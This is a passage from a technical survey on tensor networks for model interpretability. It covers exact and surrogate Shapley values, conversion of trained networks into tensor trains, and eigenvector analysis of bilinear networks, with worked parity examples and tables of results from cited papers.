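where the sum runs over every subset S that does not contain i. If we add the features in a random order, the weight is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i.

A parity classifier returns 1 for bit strings with an even number of ones and 0 for all others, so it returns 1 for the input 011. If the background is three independent fair coin tosses, the expected output stays at 1/2 until all three bits are fixed, and the last bit added raises it to 1. Each bit comes last in a third of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1/6. The three values add up to 1/2, the difference between the output for 011 and the average output.

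We could take this shortcut because we knew the function. In general, we need v(S) for all 2ⁿ subsets, and each v(S) is an average over the background. The 23 features of the security model in the previous section have about 8.4 million subsets.

### Writing the sum as a contraction

Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, turned the entire sum into one contraction. They assume that the model and the background distribution are both tensor networks, and proceed as follows:

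1. Each feature gets a switch that is on if S contains the feature. A small "router" tensor reads the switch and passes either the input's value or a background value to the model.
2. Contracting the routers with the model and the background gives a tensor that holds v(S) for every setting of the switches.
3. A separate tensor network holds the weights from the formula, with a plus sign if S contains feature i and a minus sign if it does not.
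4. Contracting the two over all the switches carries out the sum.

The weights can be written as a chain because they depend only on the size of S and on whether S contains i. The bonds need to carry a running count of the switches that are on, as the parity chain carries a running parity. They also need to record which feature i is. This takes at most n² bond values.

If the model and the background are also chains, one can merge the tensors at each position into a single chain and do the computation in polynomial time. With enough processors, it is faster still, because one can multiply neighbouring tensors in pairs and halve the length of the chain in each round, so 784 features take ten rounds. However, a polynomial-time algorithm can still be slow, and here the merged bond dimension can be as large as the product of n² and the bond dimensions of the model and the background. For a digit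 model with a bond dimension of 250, that is over 150 million times the background's bond dimension. Most of the entries would be zero, and a good implementation could skip them.

Marzouk, Bassan and Katz prove that computing exact Shapley values is #P-hard for tensor networks of arbitrary shape, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. They also cite earlier proofs that the computation is intractable even for a single sigmoid neuron with binary inputs.

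Their own results on neural networks cover binarised networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. The problem is hard even with one hidden layer, but it is easier for narrow networks because they convert into tensor trains of manageable size. The amount of computation grows as R^W, where W is the width and R limits how many matching inputs a neuron may need to fire. With R = 5, R^W is about 10 million for a width of 10 and about 10^70 for a width of 100.

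These hardness results concern exact answers in the worst case. They do not rule out good approximations, or trained networks for which exact answers are easy to compute. The paper is purely theoretical, so it gives no running times and does not explain any trained model.

The method also requires an output that a tensor network computes, such as a classifier's raw scores or a Born machine's probability. Squaring the amplitudes to get that probability also squares the bond dimension, from 120 to 14,400 in the security model. The anomaly score −log P(x) and the final choice of the highest-scoring class are generally not small tensor networks.

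### Fitting a tensor network to a black box

*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2025) avoids the large bonds with a different calculation. If each feature other than i is present independently with probability t, the expected effect of adding i is a polynomial in t of degree at most n − 1, and its integral from 0 to 1 is the Shapley value. In the parity example, adding a bit has an effect of 1/2 only if both others are present, so the polynomial is t²/2 and the integral is again 1/6. Since n values determine such a polynomial, n evaluations of the network are enough for each feature. The method works for trees as well as chains.

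TN-SHAP computes Shapley values for models that are not tensor networks. It queries the model as a black box, fits a tensor network to the outputs, and computes the values from this surrogate. It also computes interaction indices, which measure what a group of features contributes jointly beyond the contributions of its smaller subgroups.

*QuadraSHAP* (2026) points out that the results are exact for the surrogate, not for the deployed model, and that the user must also choose the bond dimension, the feature map and the region to fit. The surrogate is therefore the kind of explanation Rudin objects to, a separate model that only imitates the black box. If every v(S) is within ε of the correct value, each Shapley value is within 2ε, and an interaction among k features is within 2ᵏε. But ε is the largest error over all subsets, so nobody can measure it when there are too many subsets to check.

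Heidari, Li and Rabusseau tested the surrogate on a dense network that predicts the progression of diabetes from ten features, few enough to compute the exact values from all 1,024 subsets. Fitting the surrogate took about 250 queries. The scores below are cosine similarities between the estimated and exact values, where 1 means the two are perfectly proportional. The comparison method, KernelSHAP-IQ, estimates the values from sampled subsets.

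| Quantity | Tensor-network surrogate | Sampling, 100 queries | Sampling, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single features | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.980 |
| Pairs | 0.637 | 0.498 | 0.633 |
| Triples | 0.143 | 0.085 | 0.175 |

The surrogate was faster, taking about 70 milliseconds per explanation, including its share of the fitting time, compared with 88 to 738 milliseconds for sampling. But its estimates of pairwise interactions were only moderately accurate, and its estimates of three-way interactions were nearly useless, even though the calculation on the surrogate was exact. It did well on single features, but sampling 100 subsets did almost as well.

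A surrogate that fits well overall can still identify the wrong features. In a test where only five of 50 features affected the black box's output, one set of surrogates explained 90% of the variance in that output but identified only 64% of the relevant features on average.

*TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) uses a surrogate with the same structure as its input. For a molecule, the surrogate has one tensor per atom and one tensor-network bond per chemical bond. On molecules of up to 20 atoms from two datasets, the cosine similarity between its estimates and the exact values was above 0.99 for single atoms and about 0.96 for pairs. For triples, it was 0.48 with randomly chosen subsets and 0.91 with subsets chosen to suit the molecule's structure. The paper warns that higher-order interactions can be inaccurate even when the surrogate predicts unseen subsets well.

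Each molecule needs its own surrogate. In the main timing test, one explanation took 198 seconds, including fitting the surrogate, compared with 12 seconds for GraphSHAP-IQ, an existing method for graph networks. For most molecules, the surrogate was faster only after 50 queries about the same molecule. A fit that needed less computation and ran on a graphics processor lowered that number to about five.

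Whether a small surrogate can be faithful depends on the interactions in the black box. Katar (2026), in *Cut Rank of Coalitional Value Tensors Counts Cross-Cut Harsanyi Interactions*, defines an interaction as the part of v(S) that no smaller subset accounts for. He proves that the bond dimension needed at a cut is the number of independent patterns of interaction across the cut, plus at most two. In the parity example with a coin-toss background, the only interaction is among all three bits, which gives one pattern and a required bond dimension of two. A model can therefore have interactions of the highest possible order and still have an exact surrogate with small bonds.

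Katar also computed v(S) for every subset of words in 24 twelve-word sentences, using six language models that judged sentiment. Interactions among three or more words accounted for 14% to 27% of the variance. The required bond dimensions were moderate, and were smaller when the words were in their normal order than in random orders. This suggests that chains suit short texts, although a twelve-word sentence has few enough subsets to evaluate them all without a surrogate.

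### Exact answers to a debatable question

Even when the model itself is a tensor network, its Shapley values depend on the choice of background. For the parity classifier and the input 011, four reasonable choices give four different explanations:

| Background | First bit | Second bit | Third bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent coin tosses | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| All even strings, equally likely | 0 | 0 | 0 |
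| The single string 001 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The single string 100 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The values in all four rows are exact. In the second row, the expected output starts at 1, falls to 1/2 when we add the first bit and returns to 1 when we add the last. These effects cancel, so every bit gets a Shapley value of zero, although changing any one of them would change the classification.

The drop to 1/2 occurs because this "interventional" version of SHAP combines bits from the input with bits from other strings, and half of the combinations are odd strings that never occur in the background. A conditional version avoids this by drawing the missing features only from cases that match the known ones. But it can give credit to features the model ignores. If two features are always equal and the output is the first one, conditional SHAP divides the credit equally between them.

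The conditional version is also hard to compute. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compares several versions and model families, including weighted automata, which are chains of matrices much like tensor trains. In the table, "hard" means NP-hard or worse, and the dependent features follow a hidden Markov model.

| Model | Interventional, dependent features | Conditional, independent features | Conditional, dependent features |
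|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, sums of decision trees | Polynomial | Polynomial | Hard |
| Weighted automata | Polynomial | Polynomial | Hard |
| Tree ensembles that vote on a class | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Neural networks | Hard | Hard | Hard |

Conditional SHAP is hard to compute for chains, even though any single conditional probability is easy. Each conditional expectation is a fraction with its own denominator, the probability of the known features. A single contraction can add up exponentially many products, but not exponentially many fractions with different denominators. When features depend on one another, exact values are therefore guaranteed to be efficient to compute in general only for the version of SHAP that tests the model on unrealistic inputs.

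Marzouk, Bassan and Katz acknowledge the published criticisms of SHAP and write that they do not aim to defend its axiomatic foundations. Their theorems make the calculation reliable, so two analysts who use the same background will get the same numbers, but the theorems provide no basis for preferring one background over another.

### Other models that answer the same questions

Exact answers are guaranteed to take a manageable amount of computation on chains and trees, but not on large grids. According to Heidari and Rabusseau, the computation needed for contraction grows with χ^(τ+1), where χ is the bond dimension and the treewidth τ measures how far a network is from being a tree. The treewidth is 1 for a chain or tree, 2 for a ring and 28 for a grid of 28 by 28 tensors. At a bond dimension of 4, χ^(τ+1) is 16 for a chain and about 3 × 10^17 for the grid. Wang and colleagues note that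 networks with loops can represent more complex correlations but need much better approximate contraction to remain practical.

Many older models give exact marginals, as chains do. A hidden Markov model assumes that a system moves through hidden states and produces one feature at each step. Its probabilities are also products of matrices, one per feature, so it gives exact marginals in the same way. Such a model can represent the even strings with states that record the running parity and the latest bit, so its states have a meaning by design. Probabilistic circuits combine simple distributions through weighted sums and through products of parts that share no features. This structure lets them sum out any set of features in one pass. Chains and trees without negative entries are a special case of these circuits.

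Marzouk, Bassan and Katz prove that interventional Shapley values can also be computed exactly for decision trees and linear models, by converting these models into tensor trains. In their decision tree example, each bond value stands for one path to a leaf, so the tensor train is readable because the original tree was. A reader can also check a small tree's answer by following one path, but the MPS for digits is too large to check by hand in this way.

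Dense networks also allow some of these calculations. A language model that predicts one token at a time gives the exact probability of a complete text and can be sampled directly. But it cannot efficiently sum over every possible word at the beginning of a text, as an MPS can. An MPS therefore helps most when the missing features can be anywhere.

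## Converting a trained neural network into a tensor network

Researchers use "tensorisation" for two different ways of converting a trained neural network into tensor form. Layer-by-layer tensorisation replaces each weight matrix with a small tensor network and keeps the nonlinearities between the layers. Whole-model tensorisation replaces the function from input to output with a single chain of tensors, an MPS. Only the single chain gives exact marginals, because a nonlinearity between two layers prevents us from summing over features one tensor at a time.

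### Factorising each layer

The usual format for a layer, which *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) calls a tensor-train matrix, splits the input and output indices into several smaller ones. Hamreras, Singh and Orus (2025), in *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability*, give the example of a matrix with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs. Each input and output index is written as three digits, and each tensor in a chain of three handles one input digit and one output digit. With bonds of dimension 20, the chain holds 44,000 numbers instead of a million.

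The bond dimension differs from the ordinary rank of the matrix. The 1,000 by 1,000 identity matrix has full rank, but a chain with χ = 1 represents it exactly, because the identity copies each digit of the index separately. The digits are usually arbitrary, since neurons 437 and 438 share two digits only because of the numbering. Renumbering the neurons leaves the network's output unchanged but can change the bond dimension the chain needs.

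Layer-by-layer tensorisation works well for compression. Hamreras and colleagues trained a small image classifier with factorised layers that reached 97.8% accuracy on MNIST with 19,002 parameters, compared with 98.2% for an ordinary version with 63,050. Converting a network after training is harder. Valverde and colleagues describe it as neither systematic nor robust, because it requires a careful choice of bond dimensions and usually further training. Discarding small singular values preserves the largest patterns in the weights, which may not be the ones that matter most for the task.

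A layer with fewer parameters is not always faster, because the network has to rebuild the full list of neuron values before it can apply the nonlinearity to each one. In Pareja Monturiol and colleagues' example, a layer of the language model BERT shrinks from 2.36 million parameters to 3,850, but applying it takes 2.81 million multiplications instead of 2.36 million.

### Do factorised layers reveal anything?

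Pareja Monturiol and colleagues argue that this procedure makes a network no more interpretable or private, because it preserves the architecture. If the factorisation is exact, every neuron has the same activation as before and is no easier or harder to interpret. Gauge freedom on the new bonds does not improve privacy, because a canonical form of the layer depends only on its weight matrix. Anyone can multiply the tensors together to recover that matrix, along with any traces of the training data in it. Valverde and colleagues warn that the guarantees for an MPS can fail to hold for a converted network, and this is one example.

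Hamreras and colleagues, two of whom work at Multiverse Computing, see more potential in the bonds. They show that one can read a factorised layer as a stack of sparse linear layers, one per tensor. The bonds carry intermediate results between these layers, so an analyst can follow a computation that a dense matrix performs in one step. Contracting the tensors in a different order, or changing the gauge, gives other stacks that compute the same output. Hamreras and colleagues regard these stacks as complementary views. However, the Hadamard version of the parity chain showed that equivalent views can suggest incompatible accounts of what a component does.

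They tested the idea on MNIST using a network with a layer made of two tensors joined by a bond of dimension 32. For each of the 32 bond values, they found the 100 test images with the highest activations and the 100 with the lowest. A bond value's purity is the share of the most common digit in whichever of the two groups is more uniform. As a control, they replaced the two tensors with two ordinary linear layers, the first passing 32 values to the second.

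| Measure | Factorised layer | Two ordinary linear layers |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| Average purity | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Active values that respond to only one digit, moderate threshold | 0% to 2% | 0% to 2% |
| Active values that respond to only one digit, strict threshold | 54% | 55% |

A value "responds" to a digit here if its average activation for that digit differs from its average over all ten digits by at least 1 standard deviation (the moderate threshold) or 1.5 (the strict one). The bonds were no more selective than an ordinary layer, and were less selective by the purity measure.

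The comparison has two weaknesses. There is no nonlinearity between the two ordinary layers, so the 32 values between them also form a bond with full gauge freedom, and a change of gauge could alter the purity on either side without changing any prediction. The team also averaged the factorised layer's activations over its other indices before measuring them, which reduced the layer's 128 inputs to 16 values. The result is therefore weak evidence that bonds are harder to read, but it gives no reason to think they are easier.

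Hamreras and colleagues accept that bonds are not inherently more selective. Their argument now relies on the additional structure that bonds expose, and they leave open whether this structure leads to better explanations. They trained the layer in factorised form from the start, so their experiment does not show what one would find on the bonds of a converted network.

### Copying the whole function

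A whole network can in principle be converted exactly, but this is rarely practical. Marzouk and colleagues can convert the binarised networks of the previous section exactly, but the resulting chain is a manageable size only if the network is narrow, because the bond has to carry a running count of matching inputs for every neuron at once.

The algorithm of Pareja Monturiol and colleagues, TT-RSS (Tensor Train via Recursive Sketching from Samples), settles for an approximation. It needs only the network's outputs and a small set of example inputs, called pivots:

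1. Choose N pivots, preferably from the training data or a similar source.
2. At each feature k, cut every pivot into a beginning (the features before k) and an ending (the features after k). Run the network on every beginning combined with every value of feature k and every ending.
3. Arrange the outputs in a matrix with the endings as columns. Mix the columns with a random rotation, then use a singular value decomposition to keep only the strongest patterns. Their number becomes the bond dimension.
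4. Find the small tensor for feature k by solving linear equations that connect the patterns on its left bond with those on its right bond.

For 500 features with two settings each and 100 pivots, step 2 needs about 10 million runs of the network, while a full table would need 2⁵⁰⁰.

We can try this on a black box that returns 1 for three-bit strings with an even number of 1s and 0 for the others, using 000 and 101 as pivots. At the first bit, the endings are 00 and 01. A first bit of 0 gives the outputs (1, 0) and a first bit of 1 gives (0, 1), and these rows form the first tensor. At the second bit, the beginnings and endings are both 0 and 1. The outputs form the identity matrix if the second bit is 0 and the swap matrix X if it is 1. No patterns need to be discarded here, so without the random rotation the algorithm returns the handmade parity chain. The rotation would hide the running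 count without changing the function.

If the pivots are 000 and 011 instead, the endings after the first bit are 00 and 11. Both are even, so a first bit of 1 makes the whole string odd and gives the outputs (0, 0). The first tensor is then zero for that value, and the chain returns zero for every string that starts with 1. It matches the network on six of the eight strings, including both pivots, but is wrong on 101 and 110. Only two of the six possible pairs of even strings work as pivots, although any three even strings do. A copy can therefore match the network on all its pivots and still be wrong on other strings.

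### How well the copies match

Pareja Monturiol and colleagues converted image classifiers with two hidden layers and speech classifiers with one. The image data include Bars and Stripes, an artificial set of black-and-white images that contain either vertical bars or horizontal stripes. The speech classifiers come from the earlier privacy experiment and identify a speaker's gender, here from 500 frequency measurements. All results below use 100 pivots.

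| Task | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of the chain after conversion | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars and Stripes, 144 pixels | 100% | 99.5% | Not reported |
| Bars and Stripes, 400 pixels | 100% | 85% | Not reported |
| MNIST, reduced to 144 pixels | 98% | About 80% | Can approach 98% |
| Speech | About 82% | 70% to 75% | 78% to 80% |

On MNIST, the chain chose a different digit from the network for 20.7% of test images. Its scores were much less accurate than its choices, with a typical error 5.5 times the size of the correct scores. A model that always returned zero would have an error equal to their size. An older method that searches for its own pivots did far worse on MNIST, disagreeing with the network on 84% of images, but better on the largest Bars and Stripes images, where it disagreed on 3.9%.

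For tensor-network copies of a speech classifier, with the number of pivots fixed at 50, accuracy fell steeply as the permitted bond dimension rose, probably because errors in the individual tensors accumulate along the chain. Using more pivots made the copies more accurate and more consistent.

Retraining recovers much of the accuracy, but not necessarily the original function. If the speech network is right on 82% of recordings and the retrained chain on 79%, and there are only two possible answers, they could disagree on anywhere from 3% to 39% of recordings, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues report how accurate these models are, but not how often they agree. In their privacy tests, the chains' outputs revealed less about the accents in the training data than the networks' outputs, so the two functions clearly differ.

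The paper is inconsistent about whether the chain should match the network. When it compares TT-RSS with the older method, it describes the goal as approximating the distribution behind the data, even if the chain differs significantly from the network. When it discusses MNIST, the goal is to preserve the network's own approximation of that distribution. A chain that fits the data well is a useful model, but it can explain the network only if it also reproduces the network's mistakes.

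### Reading a phase of matter from the tensors

The paper demonstrates interpretability by reconstructing the AKLT state mentioned earlier. The state, named after Affleck, Kennedy, Lieb and Tasaki, describes a chain of quantum spins that can each take three values. One can picture each spin as two halves, each paired with half of a neighbouring spin. An MPS with bond dimension 2 represents the state exactly. In a suitable gauge and basis, the three matrices in each interior tensor are X, Y and Z, each divided by √3. X and Z are the matrices used earlier for the parity chain, and Y is XZ times the imaginary unit i.

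Pareja Monturiol and colleagues gave TT-RSS a function that returns the amplitude of any configuration in a state of 100, 200 or 500 spins. With 12 pivots, TT-RSS recovered the state exactly at all three lengths. They then used the tensors to identify the state's topological phase. Two states are in different phases if changing one into the other requires breaking certain symmetries or passing through an abrupt transition.

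The symmetries here are half-turns of all the spins about the same axis. They leave the state as a whole unchanged, so a theorem about MPS guarantees that a change of gauge can undo their effect on the tensors. We can check this directly:

- A half-turn about the z axis reverses the signs of the matrices X and Y in every tensor. A gauge change with Z undoes this, because ZXZ = −X and ZYZ = −Y, while ZZZ = Z.
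- A half-turn about the x axis reverses the signs of Y and Z, and a gauge change with X undoes this.
- The two half-turns have the same combined effect on the spins in either order. On the bonds the order matters, because ZX = −XZ.

That minus sign distinguishes this phase from the ordinary phase, where the two bond matrices give the same product in either order. Multiplying either matrix by a number changes both sides of the equation equally, so it cannot remove the sign. Changing the gauge replaces Z and X with G⁻¹ZG and G⁻¹XG, which obey the same equation. An inspector can therefore determine the sign from tensors in an arbitrary gauge without interpreting the bond values.

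The sign is also robust to errors because it can only be plus or minus. The team computed it with an established formula that does not require finding the bond matrices. Six pivots were enough to get the correct phase, even though the reconstructed state was inexact.

The local tensors did reveal something important in this example, but the conditions were ideal. The black box was the known AKLT state rather than a trained neural network, and the researchers set the bond dimension to its true value of 2 and drew the pivots from the state itself. They present the result as a proof of principle for neural networks that represent quantum states, and concede that training an MPS directly may be better for chains like this one. The method would be more valuable for two-dimensional systems, but nobody has yet adapted TT-RSS to grids.

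### Do ordinary data have such symmetries?

The AKLT analysis requires knowing in advance an exact symmetry that acts on each feature separately. Physicists can usually derive such symmetries from a system's equations, but patient records rarely have any. For example, swapping "smoker" and "non-smoker" in every record should change a medical prediction, and no theory specifies a compensating change elsewhere in the record. Mirroring an image or shifting a recording is not this kind of symmetry either, because it moves values from one feature to another.

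Bars and Stripes comes closer, because exchanging black and white in every pixel turns bars into bars and stripes into stripes. A perfect classifier would therefore give the same answer after the exchange. On each bond of an exact chain for that classifier, some matrix would compensate for the exchange, and it would separate the patterns on the bond into those that stay the same and those that change sign. This separation would restrict the choice of gauge in a meaningful way, much as the eigenvectors of Z identify the running count in the parity chain.

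But a single exchange of this kind cannot produce the minus sign of the AKLT state, which needs two symmetries whose bond matrices give a different product when multiplied in the opposite order. The designer would also already know about the exchange, so the analysis could confirm that the model respects it and show how the bonds encode it, but could not discover an unexpected concept. A trained network would probably respect the symmetry only approximately, while the theorem requires an exact symmetry.

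### When an explanation of the copy explains the original

If a chain computes exactly the same function as a network, then every marginal, sensitivity or Shapley value of the chain also holds for the network. But the chain cannot show how the network computes that function. TT-RSS uses only the network's outputs, so it cannot distinguish two networks that compute the same function with completely different neurons. In the terms of Wetzel and colleagues, the chain can support a functional interpretation of the original network but not a mechanistic one.

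Whether an approximate copy can be used to explain the network depends on the question. It can explain a particular decision only if it makes the same decision as the network, which the MNIST chain failed to do for about one image in five. Even when the decisions match, the two models may base them on different features. Suppose two features are always equal in the data, and the network uses only the first while the copy uses only the second. The models agree on every real case, but inspecting the copy would lead to the wrong conclusion about which feature the network uses. The Shapley surrogates in the previous section had a similar weakness.

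The mixed inputs in step 2 of TT-RSS can help here. Joining the beginning of one example to the ending of another can separate features that always agree in real data, and so reveal which one the network uses. Retraining on real examples with correct labels can undo this benefit, because those examples contain no such combinations. To preserve it, one could retrain the chain on the network's outputs, including those for mixed inputs. One could also measure how closely the chain and the network agree on the inputs that an explanation depends on. For a sensitivity, these are pairs of inputs that differ in one feature, and the score should change by the same amount in both models.

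In their cancer study, Pareja Monturiol and colleagues could compare their results with the known coefficients of the original logistic regressions, which is an unusually good check. They recommend the same calculations for neural networks with two hidden layers of 19 neurons, which have no such coefficients. To protect patients' privacy, they also built the chains from outputs rounded to between two and ten levels. Rounding to two levels hides how confident the original model was, so the chain has less information about how strongly each feature affects the score.

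These doubts matter less if the chain replaces the network instead of explaining it. A hospital that uses the chain for its predictions can query the model it relies on, and any disagreement with the old network then matters for accuracy rather than for faithfulness to that network. For the speech classifiers, the switch would lower accuracy by about two to four percentage points.

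## Bilinear networks that are analysed from their weights

One can design a neural network to be a tensor network from the start, instead of converting a finished one. If every nonlinearity is a multiplication, the outputs are polynomials in the inputs, and a tensor can hold their coefficients exactly. Such a network still has layers and trains in the usual way, but one can analyse it with linear algebra.

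### A layer as a third-order tensor

The building block is the bilinear layer

y = D[(Lx) ⊙ (Rx)]

where x is the input vector, L, R and D are weight matrices, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each entry of the product is a hidden neuron. It resembles the gated neurons of recent language models, except that neither factor passes through a curved function. Writing out the sums for output k gives

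yₖ = Σ B(k, i, j) xᵢxⱼ, with B(k, i, j) = Σₕ D(k, h) L(h, i) R(h, j)

B is a tensor with three indices. For a fixed output k, it is a matrix, called the interaction matrix, that gives the weight of every pair of inputs.

Since xᵢxⱼ equals xⱼxᵢ, the output depends only on the sum of B(k, i, j) and B(k, j, i). Suppose a layer has one neuron, with L = (1, 0) and R = (0, 1). It computes x₁x₂, and its interaction matrix has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). Swapping L and R gives the same function but a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). Averaging an interaction matrix with its transpose never changes the output, and here it turns both matrices into the symmetric matrix with rows (0, ½) and (½, 0).

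A purely quadratic layer returns the same output for x and −x. Adding a constant 1 to the input removes this restriction, because multiplying the other inputs by 1 produces linear terms.

Two stacked layers compute polynomials of degree up to four, and L layers reach degree 2^L. To draw the stack as a tensor network, we give each tensor in the second layer two copies of the first layer's tensor, one for each factor. This gives a tree in which all the tensors of one layer are identical and every leaf receives the whole input. A three-layer network for images of 1,024 pixels with ten outputs corresponds to a tensor with about 10^25 entries, but we only need to store the weight matrices. However, each feature enters at every leaf, so we cannot sum it out at a single tensor, as we can in an MPS.

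### Where gauge freedom remains

An MPS bond allows arbitrary mixing of its components, but an elementwise product does not. Suppose the Hadamard matrix H is applied to both factors of two hidden neurons. Without H, multiplying (1, 0) by itself gives (1, 0), and multiplying (0, 1) by itself gives (0, 1). With H, both products are (½, ½), so no later matrix can separate them. The only safe changes are reordering the neurons, rescaling their factors, and exchanging a neuron's two factors. A layer of n neurons therefore has 2n continuous directions of redundancy, compared with n² for an MPS bond of dimension n.

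The elementwise product fixes the coordinates of a network's neurons, but a different set of neurons can compute the same function. For example, one neuron can compute x₁x₂ directly, and two neurons that compute (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)², with output weights of ¼ and −¼, give the same result.

The connection between two stacked layers is still an ordinary bond with full gauge freedom. A residual stream removes most of this freedom, because a change of coordinates after one layer must also apply to the input and every other layer. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) regards the gauge as fixed when the stream carries the input's coordinates. This is right if those coordinates are pixels, but in a language model one can still rotate the whole stream, as in other transformers.

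### The eigenvectors of an output

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, read a bilinear layer by choosing an output direction, such as the score for the digit 5, and splitting its symmetric interaction matrix Q into eigenvectors:

xᵀQx = Σ λᵢ (vᵢ · x)²

Each eigenvector vᵢ is a pattern in the input, and its eigenvalue λᵢ determines how strongly a match raises or lowers the output. The patterns do not interact, so their contributions add up.

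The matrix with rows (0, ½) and (½, 0) has eigenvalues ½ and −½, with eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The formula becomes

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

If we write bit 0 as +1 and bit 1 as −1, this product is the parity of two bits. The first pattern responds when the bits are equal, and the second when they differ. The eigenvectors are unique here except for their signs, because the eigenvalues differ. But we can still interpret the layer as multiplying two bits if we look at the single neuron, or as comparing two detectors if we look at the eigenvectors.

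Pearce and colleagues trained image classifiers with one bilinear layer on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. For each digit, only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large. The leading eigenvectors, drawn as images, resembled strokes or whole digits, and those for clothing showed edges such as the gap between trouser legs. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The leading eigenvectors from separate training runs had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. The raw tensors of two separately trained MPS models would not normally match this closely, because each run can end in a different gauge.

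The pictures also revealed overfitting. When the model was trained without added noise, some eigenvectors concentrated on pixels near the edge of the image that are almost always blank. Using only the weights, the team constructed patterns from these eigenvectors that made the model misclassify an image when added to it. This is better evidence for the interpretation of the eigenvectors than a picture that looks plausible.

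In another test, which had a known answer, a classifier had to decide whether an image resembled either one particular handwritten 1 or its negative. The trained bilinear model had one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector matched the target 1. Earlier researchers had solved the same puzzle for a conventional network, but they needed the dataset and a hint. The comparison is not quite fair, because the bilinear method does not work on the conventional network. The task also suits a bilinear model, because each eigenvector's response is squared and is therefore the same for an image and its negative.

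### Quadratic features in language models

Because it is not obvious which output directions to examine in a deep language model, Pearce and colleagues took them from sparse autoencoders. This part of their analysis therefore depends on data as well as weights. One feature in a six-layer model trained on children's stories promotes positive words after a negation, as in "not bad". Its interaction matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, and works much like the two-bit example. A negative-sentiment feature on its own activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel. If a negation is also present, the eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue dominates.

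The two eigenvectors predicted the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 when the feature was active. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit. But they also examined many features in three models of up to 335 million parameters. A single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 on inputs where the feature was active, and two gave more than 0.75 for most features.

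These figures depend on the autoencoder. When the team trained one 16 times as long, the average correlation for two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, although the reconstruction error barely changed. The simple structure is therefore partly a property of the chosen features.

Eigenvectors must also be orthogonal, so a single eigenvector can mix two overlapping strokes, just as the Schmidt form mixed two digit shapes. Pearce and colleagues accept that an eigenvector is not guaranteed to have a single meaning, and suggest that sparse decompositions of the tensor might help.

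### Finding structure across several layers

Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, extended the analysis to stacks of bilinear layers without a residual stream, which they call χ-nets. These have full gauge freedom between layers, so the team adapted the canonical form for trees:

1. Starting at the input, make each layer's tensor orthonormal and pass the remaining factor to both inputs of the next layer.
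2. Starting at the output, compute a matrix for each bond that measures how strongly the rest of the network uses each direction on it.
3. Find the eigenvectors of that matrix, use them as the new coordinates, and discard the directions with the smallest eigenvalues.

All copies of a tensor in the same layer are identical, so one calculation per layer is enough. The number of operations grows with the fourth power of the width, and the storage for a full layer tensor grows with the cube. At a width of 4,096, each layer tensor has about 69 billion entries.

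The team tested the method on SVHN, a set of street photographs of house-number digits, with a three-layer network of width 256. They could discard about 70% of the bond dimensions without losing accuracy, and about 90% with a small loss. Decomposing each layer separately had not revealed this structure. The table gives the effective number of dimensions on each bond, which gives large singular values more weight than small ones.

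| Bond | Each layer decomposed separately | Whole network taken into account |
|---|---|---|
| After the embedding | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| After layer 1 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| After layer 2 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| After layer 3 | 229.2 | 5.7 |

A layer can compute many combinations that later layers hardly use. Decomposing each layer separately counts all of them, while decomposing the whole network at once leaves out those with little effect on the final tensor.

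The simplified network was also easier to interpret. In the first two layers, products with the constant accounted for about 90% of the size of the interaction weights, so these layers mostly added patterns together. Dooms and colleagues could therefore trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels almost as if the network had one layer, and the resulting images looked like digits.

This is a favourable case because the extra layers added little, raising accuracy from 83.8% with one layer to 85.4% with three. The team expects deeper models with interactions across many layers to be harder to interpret. ReLU networks of the same depth were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points more accurate, although the team describes the accuracy as equal to that of conventional networks. Their error bound applies to the tensor, and they leave a bound on the model's loss for future work.

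### A cosine similarity for whole functions

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use the tensor to compare networks. Ordinary cosine similarity between weight matrices changes when one reorders the neurons. Comparing outputs avoids that problem but can miss behaviour that the test data never trigger. *Tensor similarity* is the cosine of the angle between the tensors that represent the two functions:

sim(A, B) = ⟨A|M|B⟩ / √(⟨A|M|A⟩ ⟨B|M|B⟩)

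A and B are the weight tensors of the two models, and M specifies how to compare their entries. In the simplest version, M averages each tensor over all orderings of its input indices, and the corresponding entries are then multiplied and summed as usual. The two one-neuron layers at the start of this section have a cosine similarity of 0 without this averaging, because their nonzero entries are in different places. Averaging makes their tensors identical, so the similarity becomes 1.

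Each polynomial of a given degree corresponds to exactly one symmetric tensor. With full averaging, the similarity is therefore 1 only if one function is a positive multiple of the other, regardless of how the networks compute them. For example, the single neuron for x₁x₂ and the pair of neurons for the squares have a similarity of 1. The paper describes this as verifying identical "internal logic", but in the terms of Wetzel and colleagues it is a functional rather than a mechanistic comparison.

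For a deep network, the full tensor is too large to write down. The team instead builds up the comparison one layer at a time with a Gram matrix G, whose entry (a, b) measures the similarity between unit a in one model and unit b in the other:

1. Set G to the identity at the input, because both models receive the same features.
2. Compute P = (L_A G L_Bᵀ) ⊙ (R_A G R_Bᵀ), which compares the matching factors of every pair of neurons.
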